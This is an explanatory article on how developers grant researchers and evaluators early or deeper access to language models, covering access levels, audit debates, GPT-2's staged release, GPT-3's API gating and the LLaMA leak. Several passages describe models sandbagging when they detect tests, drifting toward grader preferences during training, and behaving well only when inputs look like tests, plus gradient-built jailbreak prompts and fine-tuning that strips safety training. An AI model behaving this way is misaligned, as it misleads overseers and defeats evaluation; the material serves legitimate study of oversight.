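# Early and privileged access to large language models for researchers and trusted partners

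## Who gets access, to what, and what it lets them study

Early and privileged access to a large language model means using the model before the public can buy it, or examining its workings in ways that paying customers can't. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, a fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The company that trains the model, its developer, usually decides who gets this access. Developers have given it to university researchers, government institutes, business customers, companies that defend computer networks, and outside evaluators, who test a model without working for its developer. A trusted partner is anyone a developer or a government has vetted and given more access than the public has.

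### From training to public sale

Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and share it, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Partly for this reason and partly for commercial ones, many developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer.

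A language model goes through several stages before launch. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example answers and graded attempts, so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. The developer saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. The developer also adds further safeguards around the model, mainly classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. Staff may already be using the model for their own work by then. The developer tests one or more candidate versions before launch.

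Outsiders could get access at any of these points, but they have mostly got it near the end. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in its 2026 post *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that until recently outside evaluations often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice of letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane defines structured access as constructing "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" through technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls must prevent the user from doing harm with the system and from getting around the controls by modifying or reproducing it. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved users access through an API.

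Model weights are both information that people can read and copy and a tool that, on the right computer, can write essays or sort social media posts. Withholding part of the information is a poor way to control the tool. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, while the rest could not generate any text. With an API, the developer can instead set rules, watch for breaches, ban a customer, and withdraw a capability that turns out badly.

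Shevlane acknowledges that this gives the developer a lot of power, but argues that open release would not share out that power either, because users could do as they like with the model but would have no say over what anyone else does with it. Only governments or independent bodies could spread the decision more widely. That seems right, but four years later *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described third-party access as "dependent on developer discretion".

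### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Two arrangements called "early access" can have almost nothing in common. They can differ in who gets access, what participants receive and when, who pays, and what participants may publish.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms on which outside organisations test its models before launch. The testers are specialists who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. By default they get the version meant for the public, but where a test needs more, OpenAI has supplied early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's reasoning text. OpenAI offers all of them payment or subsidised use of its models, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. Testers choose their own methods, but they may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has approved it in writing.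 Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, everything an unreleased model outputs is confidential. Several testers have still published detailed reports.

Access can require paying for hardware as well as fees. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it usable. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but the paper reports that running it even at reduced precision took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Through an API, the same model cost $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million of output. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process and generate, often short words or parts of longer ones. A researcher who has the weights but no hardware is therefore worse off in practice than one with an API account and a modest grant.

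### What each depth of access allows

The access outsiders get largely determines what they can find out. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access into sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and getting information about how the developer made it. Auditors use coarser terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access gives a full view and the freedom to retrain the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the results of the developer's own tests.

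Sampling is the shallowest form of access. The outsider sends prompts and reads the answers, preferably with a script that can repeat the process thousands of times. Many tests of dangerous capabilities need little more than this, since the evaluator gives the model a few hundred virology or hacking problems and counts the correct answers.

Output probabilities come next. Before each token, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, in the standard case by

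p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, and an ordinary customer may see only the draw. Someone who sees the probabilities can tell an answer that was nearly certain from one that won by a hair. Research on robustness leans on this, because it asks how much disturbance would tip a model from a safe answer into a harmful one.

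Researchers need to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. The studies that Casper and colleagues collected suggest the ability is only hidden, because fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a language model's safety training almost entirely.

A safeguards-off model, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only", answers any request, including harmful ones. Evaluators need it to measure the most a model can do, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave such a model to a panel of experts, who tested it on their own biological scenarios and scored how much its guidance would help novices versus experts.

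Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide the unedited version, called the raw chain of thought, from customers. Studies of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose when it detects a test, depend heavily on this text because the answer alone doesn't show whether a mistake was deliberate. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including access to raw chains of thought. This text has limits as evidence, however. Casper and colleagues cite work finding that language models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match the reasoning behind them.

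Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, and research that tries to explain a model's inner workings needs access to them. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. An auditor who can only prompt the model has to look for a slant in its answers. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics at all, which is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than finding no slant in the answers.

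Access to earlier checkpoints can mean receiving a single early copy of a model or a series of copies from across training. A single copy, provided some time before launch, mainly gives researchers more time. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. A series of copies lets researchers trace how a behaviour developed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on how models change during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a grader rewards good attempts. As that training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for, a trend that the final copy alone would not have shown.

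Researchers who have the training data, or can at least search it, can investigate whether a model's behaviour is copied from that data or new. Bucknall and Trager interviewed a researcher who studied how training on human ratings changes behaviour that the ratings never covered. Without the data, this researcher could not tell whether a worrying answer was a real generalisation or drawn from the model's training text.

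Some safety questions are about a company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff run a model, or whether its in-house tests for deception really measure deception. Outsiders answer these questions by reading documents and talking to people. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by the research organisation Transluce, describes such a study. Transluce staff work on OpenAI's premises for six weeks and review the scope and quality of the company's own alignment evaluations.

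### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager studied which forms of access safety researchers use and which they lack. They collected safety-relevant papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, added papers citing them, and filtered both groups for relevance, leaving 66. For each paper they recorded the research area, the model, and how the researchers accessed it. They also interviewed 12 researchers of varying seniority.

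Company and university papers differed sharply in where their models came from. Of the 37 company papers, 26 studied only models that the researchers or their organisation had built. Of the 18 university papers, one did, while ten used openly released models, five used an API, and two mixed their sources. Access also varied by research area. None of the 19 papers on alignment, which tries to make models behave as users want, relied on an API, while five of the 15 evaluation papers did. Outsiders using a commercial API could mostly study how a model performed, and much less often how to change it or why it behaved as it did.

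Seven interviewees, all primarily in academia, said that access could determine whether a project happened. Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. The report gives the example of a researcher who published an analysis attributing a model's odd behaviour to its training on human ratings, then learned that the model had never had such training. People who build evaluations were more satisfied, because plain sampling was enough for much of their work if they could afford it. One doctoral student said that statistically significant results got expensive without free credits.

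Bucknall and Trager used this to design a "research API" that would add five things to the commercial product: better information about each model, output probabilities with a choice of sampling method, continued access to old versions, fine-tuning, and families of models that differ in only one respect. Researchers who had earned more trust would get the more sensitive features. Bucknall and Trager left out activations and weights because they are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature.

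The sample overrepresents the companies because the search began with their publications, and it cannot include studies that nobody did. I would be surprised if either problem overturned the contrast between company and university researchers, but there were only twelve interviews.

The verdict on evaluations is now out of date. The interviewees expected plain sampling to fall short as models improved, and Apollo Research now counts models' ability to recognize tests among the reasons that checks on a final checkpoint are not enough.

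### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues went further and argued that a model's answers alone cannot support a rigorous audit. Their main point is that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, by producing it, but cannot prove that none exists without further assumptions. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

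White-box methods make the search for failures much more efficient. Gradients show how a small change to each number in the model or its input would shift the output, so a program can use them to steer toward an input that breaks the model, while a black-box tester has to search without that guidance. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model, whose gradients they had, and then trying them on the closed models. The resulting prompts can look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

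mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a working auditor of algorithms, rejects each of the paper's objections to black-box audits. The blogger argues that auditors should determine whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find out why, because an auditor who did both would have an incentive to find only fixable problems. In response to the objection about guessing inputs, the blogger says their own audits use all the available historical data on how a system treated actual people.

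That answer works well for a hiring or lending system with years of decisions behind it. An unreleased language model has no such history, and some of the failures its testers worry about are too rare to show up in an average. The division of labour between auditors and engineers is also no argument against access to gradients or fine-tuning, which help to find failures in the first place. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence about the actual system, and leaves open where auditors need more. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to analyse the inner workings of a large model thoroughly.

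### A failure in one run of 10,000

Some arithmetic makes the dispute more concrete. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 runs, at random, and the evaluator always recognises the misbehaviour. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, an evaluator who does 5,000 runs has about a 39% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) runs, or about 30,000. At the same rate, a model that handles a million runs a day would misbehave about 100 times a day.

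Whether 30,000 runs is a lot depends on how much the model writes in each one. Solaiman and colleagues list a price of $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that price, 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens cost $450, and 30,000 long tasks of 100,000 tokens cost $45,000. The evaluator also has to read or grade the results.

Output probabilities can let an evaluator measure rare misbehaviour without many thousands of runs. Suppose the misbehaviour is one particular ten-token sentence, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.4 given the tokens before it. The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who can score a chosen text can find this in a single pass by feeding in the sentence and multiplying the ten probabilities. But the evaluator must know which sentence to look for, and misbehaviour in a long task can take countless forms.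 A more ordinary benefit is that probabilities reduce the variance of test results, so evaluators need fewer samples, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

Evaluators with access to gradients or fine-tuning can use them to raise a model's failure rate. If a gradient-guided prompt raises it to 1 in 100, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A failure found this way shows that the model can misbehave, but not how often it would do so without that prompt.

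The raw chain of thought can reveal near misses. If the model proposes the forbidden act in its reasoning in 1 run of 500, and carries it out in one twentieth of those cases, the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 5,000 runs yield about ten suspicious passages. A reliable way to read activations would be better still. In 2023, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees hoped for a tool that detects untruthfulness inside the network, so that "we don't have to run a million samples through the model", but called the idea "pretty pie-in-the-sky".

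Access to company records may offer the easiest way to find rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs and staff have already run it a million times, the logs should contain about 100 instances for the evaluator to find. Logs from real use also help with the weakest assumption in the calculation, that the model behaves the same way in a test as outside one. If it behaves well whenever an input looks like a test, 30,000 clean test runs prove very little, and another 30,000 would not help.

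### Three access levels, and rigour against security

Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale that evaluators and developers could use to state what access a test involved. They considered access to the model, information about it, and time to test it separately, then combined them into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sampling, with checkpoints, safeguards-off versions, raw chain of thought, and a switch for the classifiers | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, output probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning toward any chosen objective, full access to classifiers |
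| Information | Standing instructions to the model, its tools and permissions, outline of training topics, brief statements about in-house tests, details of safeguards | Detailed methods of in-house tests, tool configurations and settings | Breakdown of training data, full in-house reports and transcripts, safeguard thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
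| Suggested use | Minor updates, or models of low risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or launches that hinge on the results |

The levels follow the wording of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is also where the 20 days come from.

AL1 gives more access than its "black-box" label suggests, including a model with safeguards off and the raw chain of thought. Its 20 days are also well above practice at the time, since the paper reports that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper describes AL1 testers as short of time, yet it gives them the same minimum time as AL2 testers.

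Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes tests more rigorous. Evaluators miss fewer dangerous capabilities, and they also raise fewer false alarms, because they can rerun tests and have the context to interpret them. Governments and customers then have more reason to trust the results. But deeper access also increases the risk of leaks and misuse. An outsider may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from its output probabilities. A malicious evaluator could use a model with its safeguards off to help with a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time.

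Their judgement is that developers can probably manage these risks, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach". The remedies include interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, accounts that expire, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms on site. Casper and colleagues had made similar proposals. One was to let auditors write their tests on a mock model and then have the developer run them on the real one; another was to follow the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. (The two papers are not independent witnesses, since Casper is an author of both.)

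The case for AL2 looks strong because developers had already granted most of its components to someone at some point. AL3 is more speculative. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and Casper and colleagues consider it an unsolved research problem to build an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at the same time.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to model internals, source code and training data as "highly limited". By September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading developers had committed to giving outside evaluators access close to that of their own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would send embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for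 weeks or months. Apollo Research's team of six has four months at OpenAI, under what Apollo Research calls "scoped rules of access".

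## GPT-2 and GPT-3: from research partners to a paid service

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and said it would not release the model. The company had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given a few lines, GPT-2 could continue in a similar style for a page or more. However, a good sample usually took several tries, and the model sometimes wrote about fires under water.

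OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses of GPT-2 that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full weights, training code and training data. It called this an experiment, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that some researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped that withholding the model would at least limit who could do so at first, and give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish.

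### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it named the approach "staged release" and explained that this meant publishing a family of models gradually and studying the effects after each step.

| 2019 | Model released (parameters) | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper |
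| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program that detects GPT-2's text |

In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest models with selected partners, about three months before it released the 774-million-parameter model to the public and six months before it released the full model.

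Many machine-learning researchers thought the whole thing was a publicity campaign. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called it a stunt, according to VentureBeat. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained in a post quoted by The Next Web that OpenAI had given journalists early access to the results under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

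Critics also objected that outsiders could not fully check OpenAI's results without the model. People who worked on AI policy were much more supportive. A retrospective on 2019 from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as largely glad that someone had started developing norms for risky publications, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

Staged release could only work if other groups held back too. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own version in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University did publish theirs, releasing a 1.5 billion parameter model in August, at least two months before OpenAI released its own. *OpenGPT-2* points out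 that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate.

In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for spotting text that such models had written. OpenAI's own experiments partly support him. Detectors trained on text from small models did worse on text from large ones, while detectors trained on a large model's text also worked well on text from smaller models. But training these detectors requires only samples of text, not access to the model, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting in May. Among outsiders, only OpenAI's partners and anyone able to build a copy could fine-tune the full model and check whether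 detectors still caught its output.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the same magazine that staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the approach on similar grounds, saying that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

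### The partners and their contract

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) names four partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a model. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, looked at how extremists could misuse GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing prompts to expose the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on a specialised subject. OpenAI's final report includes papers only from Cornell and CTEC, and describes the other two projects as still under way.

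Each partner received the model under a non-commercial contract, access to a secure interface for sampling from the larger versions, or both. The licence was free and ran for a fixed evaluation period. Each partner could use the model only for purposes OpenAI had approved for that partner, and could not pass it on. Partners had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end.

The contract also required a partner to send OpenAI its manuscript 30 days before submitting it anywhere, and to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety ground. OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited", while the partner's was unlimited. This imbalance may help explain why the agreements took what Solaiman and colleagues call extensive negotiation.

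They doubted that this would scale. As one alternative, they suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models under the same terms, much as genetics consortia share data. They also warned that each additional partner makes a model more likely to get out early through a hack or a leak, which is what happened to Meta's LLaMA in 2023.

### Can readers tell?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch did the Cornell work. At first they gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, picked the most readable continuations by hand, and asked people whether the result was credible. In one group, 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. In a comparison of model sizes, readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger models was about 75%, statistically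 similar to that for real articles.

Picking stories by hand mimics what a propagandist with time to choose would do, but it hides how much of the output is poor. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without hand-picking. OpenAI generated 300 stories from each of the three larger models, starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

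The mean scores were 6.07 for the 355 million model, 6.72 for the 774 million model and 6.91 for the full model. If the rescaling was linear, it subtracted 2 from each total, so 6.91 corresponds to an average rating just under 3 out of 4. The full model got 19 perfect scores and the 774 million model got 14, but the difference in their mean scores was not statistically significant.

In their written answers, people who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. One reader did object that their story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers thought the article might be fake news, but none suggested that a human hadn't written it.

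The gap of 0.19 between the two largest models may not reflect a real difference between them. All the stories grew out of one sentence about one event. Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another, so the gap could come from differences between the groups of readers. Each model also had only 200 readers. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is only a guess, the standard error on the gap would be about 0.2, as large as the gap. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers.

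### Propaganda and the limits of detection

CTEC fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on four collections of writing: white supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of Islamic State, anarchist texts, and Marxist-Leninist texts. The researchers then prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of the answer back in three times, and joined the four outputs. They did this about 50 times per model.

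Nobody has a good measure of ideology in a text, so the researchers used two indirect ones. They looked for the terms most distinctive of each model's output, and they checked whether a clustering program would sort the outputs by ideology, which it mostly did. The models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources but made some mistakes. The white supremacist model once produced text calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out arguments against Christianity in order to rebut them.

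CTEC then ran the outputs through Grover, a detector built by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Fine-tuning made Grover much worse at recognising GPT-2's text, at least in a small sample. But Grover labelled nearly all human writing correctly, so CTEC argued that it was still useful. If it flags even 1 or 2% of an account's posts, an expert has reasonable grounds to suspect a machine. That holds only if the false-alarm rate is well below 1%, because a detector that wrongly flags one human text in a hundred would flag about 1% of an ordinary person's posts.

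False alarms also limit OpenAI's own detector, which was right about 95% of the time on a test set that was half human and half GPT-2. Real platforms have a much smaller share of synthetic text. If 1% of a million posts come from a model and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but wrongly flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. At 99.9% accuracy, about ten flags in eleven would be correct. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy. In November it concluded that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and recommended adding human judgement and metadata, such as how quickly an account writes.

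Text from larger models was also harder to detect. A very simple classifier distinguished human text from the smallest model's with 88% accuracy and from the largest model's with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How the findings entered the decision

OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings could still change its plan to publish the full model. It also said it had become generally more cautious because of evidence of how convincing GPT-2 was. In November, OpenAI cited the second Cornell study as a reason to go ahead with publication. The scores made OpenAI "more inclined to release" the full model because they seemed only slightly higher than those of the 774-million-parameter version.

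Both reactions are reasonable, but the standard of comparison had changed from real journalism to OpenAI's most recently published model. This is a general weakness of staged release. When a developer compares each model only with the previous one, a series of small steps can add up to a large change without any of them seeming like a reason to stop. Here the larger jump in credibility came between the 355 million and 774 million parameter models, and OpenAI had already published the 774 million parameter model when its credibility was measured in the second study.

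CTEC's finding that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda did not delay the release. OpenAI had reasons to proceed. People were using the smaller models to complete code and correct grammar, others had already replicated the full model, and larger models had come out since August. OpenAI also said it was finishing the sequence of releases partly to give other developers a complete test case.

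OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had watched public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no working code. This is decent evidence about amateurs but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, weak evidence about states and organised criminals. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The evidence also dates from before OpenAI published the model in question.

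OpenAI learned from its partners, but it is hard to find a decision that they changed. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers control the spread of their work, argues that the research community did not have a very central role in working out GPT-2's risks. Shevlane still credits staged release with an important innovation, a feedback loop in which the lab watches how people use one model before it shares the next.

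### GPT-3: access by application

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020, it launched its first commercial product, an API (OpenAI, 2020). The API began as a private beta, a trial for invited users, and The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the first two months would be free. Early users included the search company Algolia, the study site Quizlet, Reddit, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, where CTEC is based. Others had to request access and wait.

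OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that hardly anyone except big companies could afford to run them, so a service would reach more people than a download. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by adjusting or ending access.

Customers with an account still needed OpenAI to review an application before they could offer it to the public. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky and open-ended it was, and what the customer would do about misuse. Open-endedness mattered because an application that lets anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject gives its users nearly direct access to the model. Customers could make an application safer by limiting its topics or the length of its outputs, filtering the results, or having a person check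 them.

In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services, as part of a partnership the two companies had announced the year before (OpenAI, 2020). The license did not affect existing API customers. By then, the waitlist for API access had tens of thousands of applications.

OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021, when it let developers in supported countries sign up and start at once (OpenAI, 2021). It said that progress on its safeguards had made this possible. By then these included a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. OpenAI still reviewed developers' applications before they went live.

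### What an API controls that a download does not

OpenAI lost control of each GPT-2 model when it published the weights. It kept GPT-3's weights, so it could monitor customers, limit their use and end their access.

OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) shows these controls in use nine months after launch. More than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Depending on the application, OpenAI required customers to add measures such as rate limits, user identity checks, or human review of outputs. A rate limit caps how many requests a user can make in a given time. This hinders spam and mass disinformation, the main worries about GPT-2, though it doesn't prevent a single harmful message.

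The volume also explains why OpenAI had people review applications and left most of the text to software. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading a day's output would have taken about 37,500 people.

The clearest example of the power to withdraw access came later. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI would probably never have seen them. But an API operator can stop only the abuse it notices, and hackers who lose access to one model can look for another.

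Both revenue and safety gave OpenAI reasons to sell access to the model while keeping its weights private. To bill customers, OpenAI had to identify them, count their requests and be able to close their accounts, and it needed the same abilities to police misuse. A customer with a copy of the weights could stop paying and remove the filters. It is therefore hard to tell from the 2020 decision how much each motive mattered, and OpenAI was open about having both.

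Safety and sales are more likely to call for different policies once a service is running, because checks take staff time and put customers off. OpenAI dropped application review in March 2023, and its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the change to better automated monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* adds the company's explanation that it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications. The review may still have been useful, since people with bad plans may not have applied, or may have fixed their plans to pass. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that one of its biggest concerns had been how to become "super friendly to developers". Dropping the review removed an obstacle to sales, though safety could plausibly have been a reason to keep it.

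### The seller chooses who studies the product

Gating did limit misuse. It also meant that a researcher who wanted to examine GPT-3 needed the permission of the company selling it.

OpenAI ran an academic access programme, which by September 2020 had tens of thousands of applicants and places for "a very limited number of researchers". OpenAI chose to give priority to work on fairness and representation. This was sensible, since it knew that GPT-3 produced biased text, but researchers who thought another problem was more urgent had to wait. The early results came from the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI already knew these groups, which were competent and had relevant experience. Middlebury had been a partner on GPT-2, and researchers at the other two had built Grover and followed a similar staged release.

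By November 2021 OpenAI prohibited GPT-3 customers from knowingly generating hateful content, deceptive content, or content meant to influence politics. These are good rules for a commercial service, but they also cover much of what CTEC and Cornell had produced in 2019 to find out whether GPT-2 was dangerous. OpenAI said that it worked with researchers who wanted to study such harms, so a similar study could go ahead, but only with the company's agreement. Anyone with a suitable computer could still repeat the 2019 experiments on GPT-2 without asking.

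Few academics could have run a model as large as GPT-3, so it would be unfair to compare its API with giving every university the weights. API-only access held back people who wanted to study the model's internals. OpenAI conceded in 2024 that open weights help academic research of this kind.

An API can still accommodate such researchers. Shevlane proposed that developers let academics run tests on a private model's inner workings without giving them a copy of the model.

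## LLaMA: model files for approved researchers

Unlike OpenAI, Meta sent researchers the model itself. In May 2022 it released OPT, a family of language models that closely followed GPT-3 in size and design. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. Meta gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to people in universities, government, civil society or industrial research who asked for it. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists its licence as non-commercial.

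In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wanted to spare researchers the limits of API-only access, which they had run into themselves. They had to test GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, where they could not reproduce its published scores on one reading test. OPT-175B also did considerably better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech. They suggested that the API might include safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, or that OPT might have learned from the unmoderated social media posts in its training data, but someone with only API access can't easily tell which explanation is right.

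Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the same groups could apply for access as with OPT-175B, and the company would judge each application individually. The licence again allowed only research use, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

The new models were much easier to run. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained fairly small models on between 1 and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, compared with 180 billion for OPT. Training this way takes longer, but each later use takes less computing power. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics processor. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, LLaMA-13B takes up 26 gigabytes and OPT-175B 350. Many more people could therefore use a copy of LLaMA than a stolen copy of OPT-175B,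 which few had the hardware to run.

### The leak

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to a torrent of the LLaMA files on the anonymous message board 4chan. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that someone had filed a request to add it to Meta's code page. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

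Meta didn't deny the leak, and a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process." The spokesperson defended the release strategy, and the company kept sharing LLaMA with approved researchers. Meta also sent copyright notices to have copies removed. One notice succeeded on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but a torrent has no site operator who can act on a notice.

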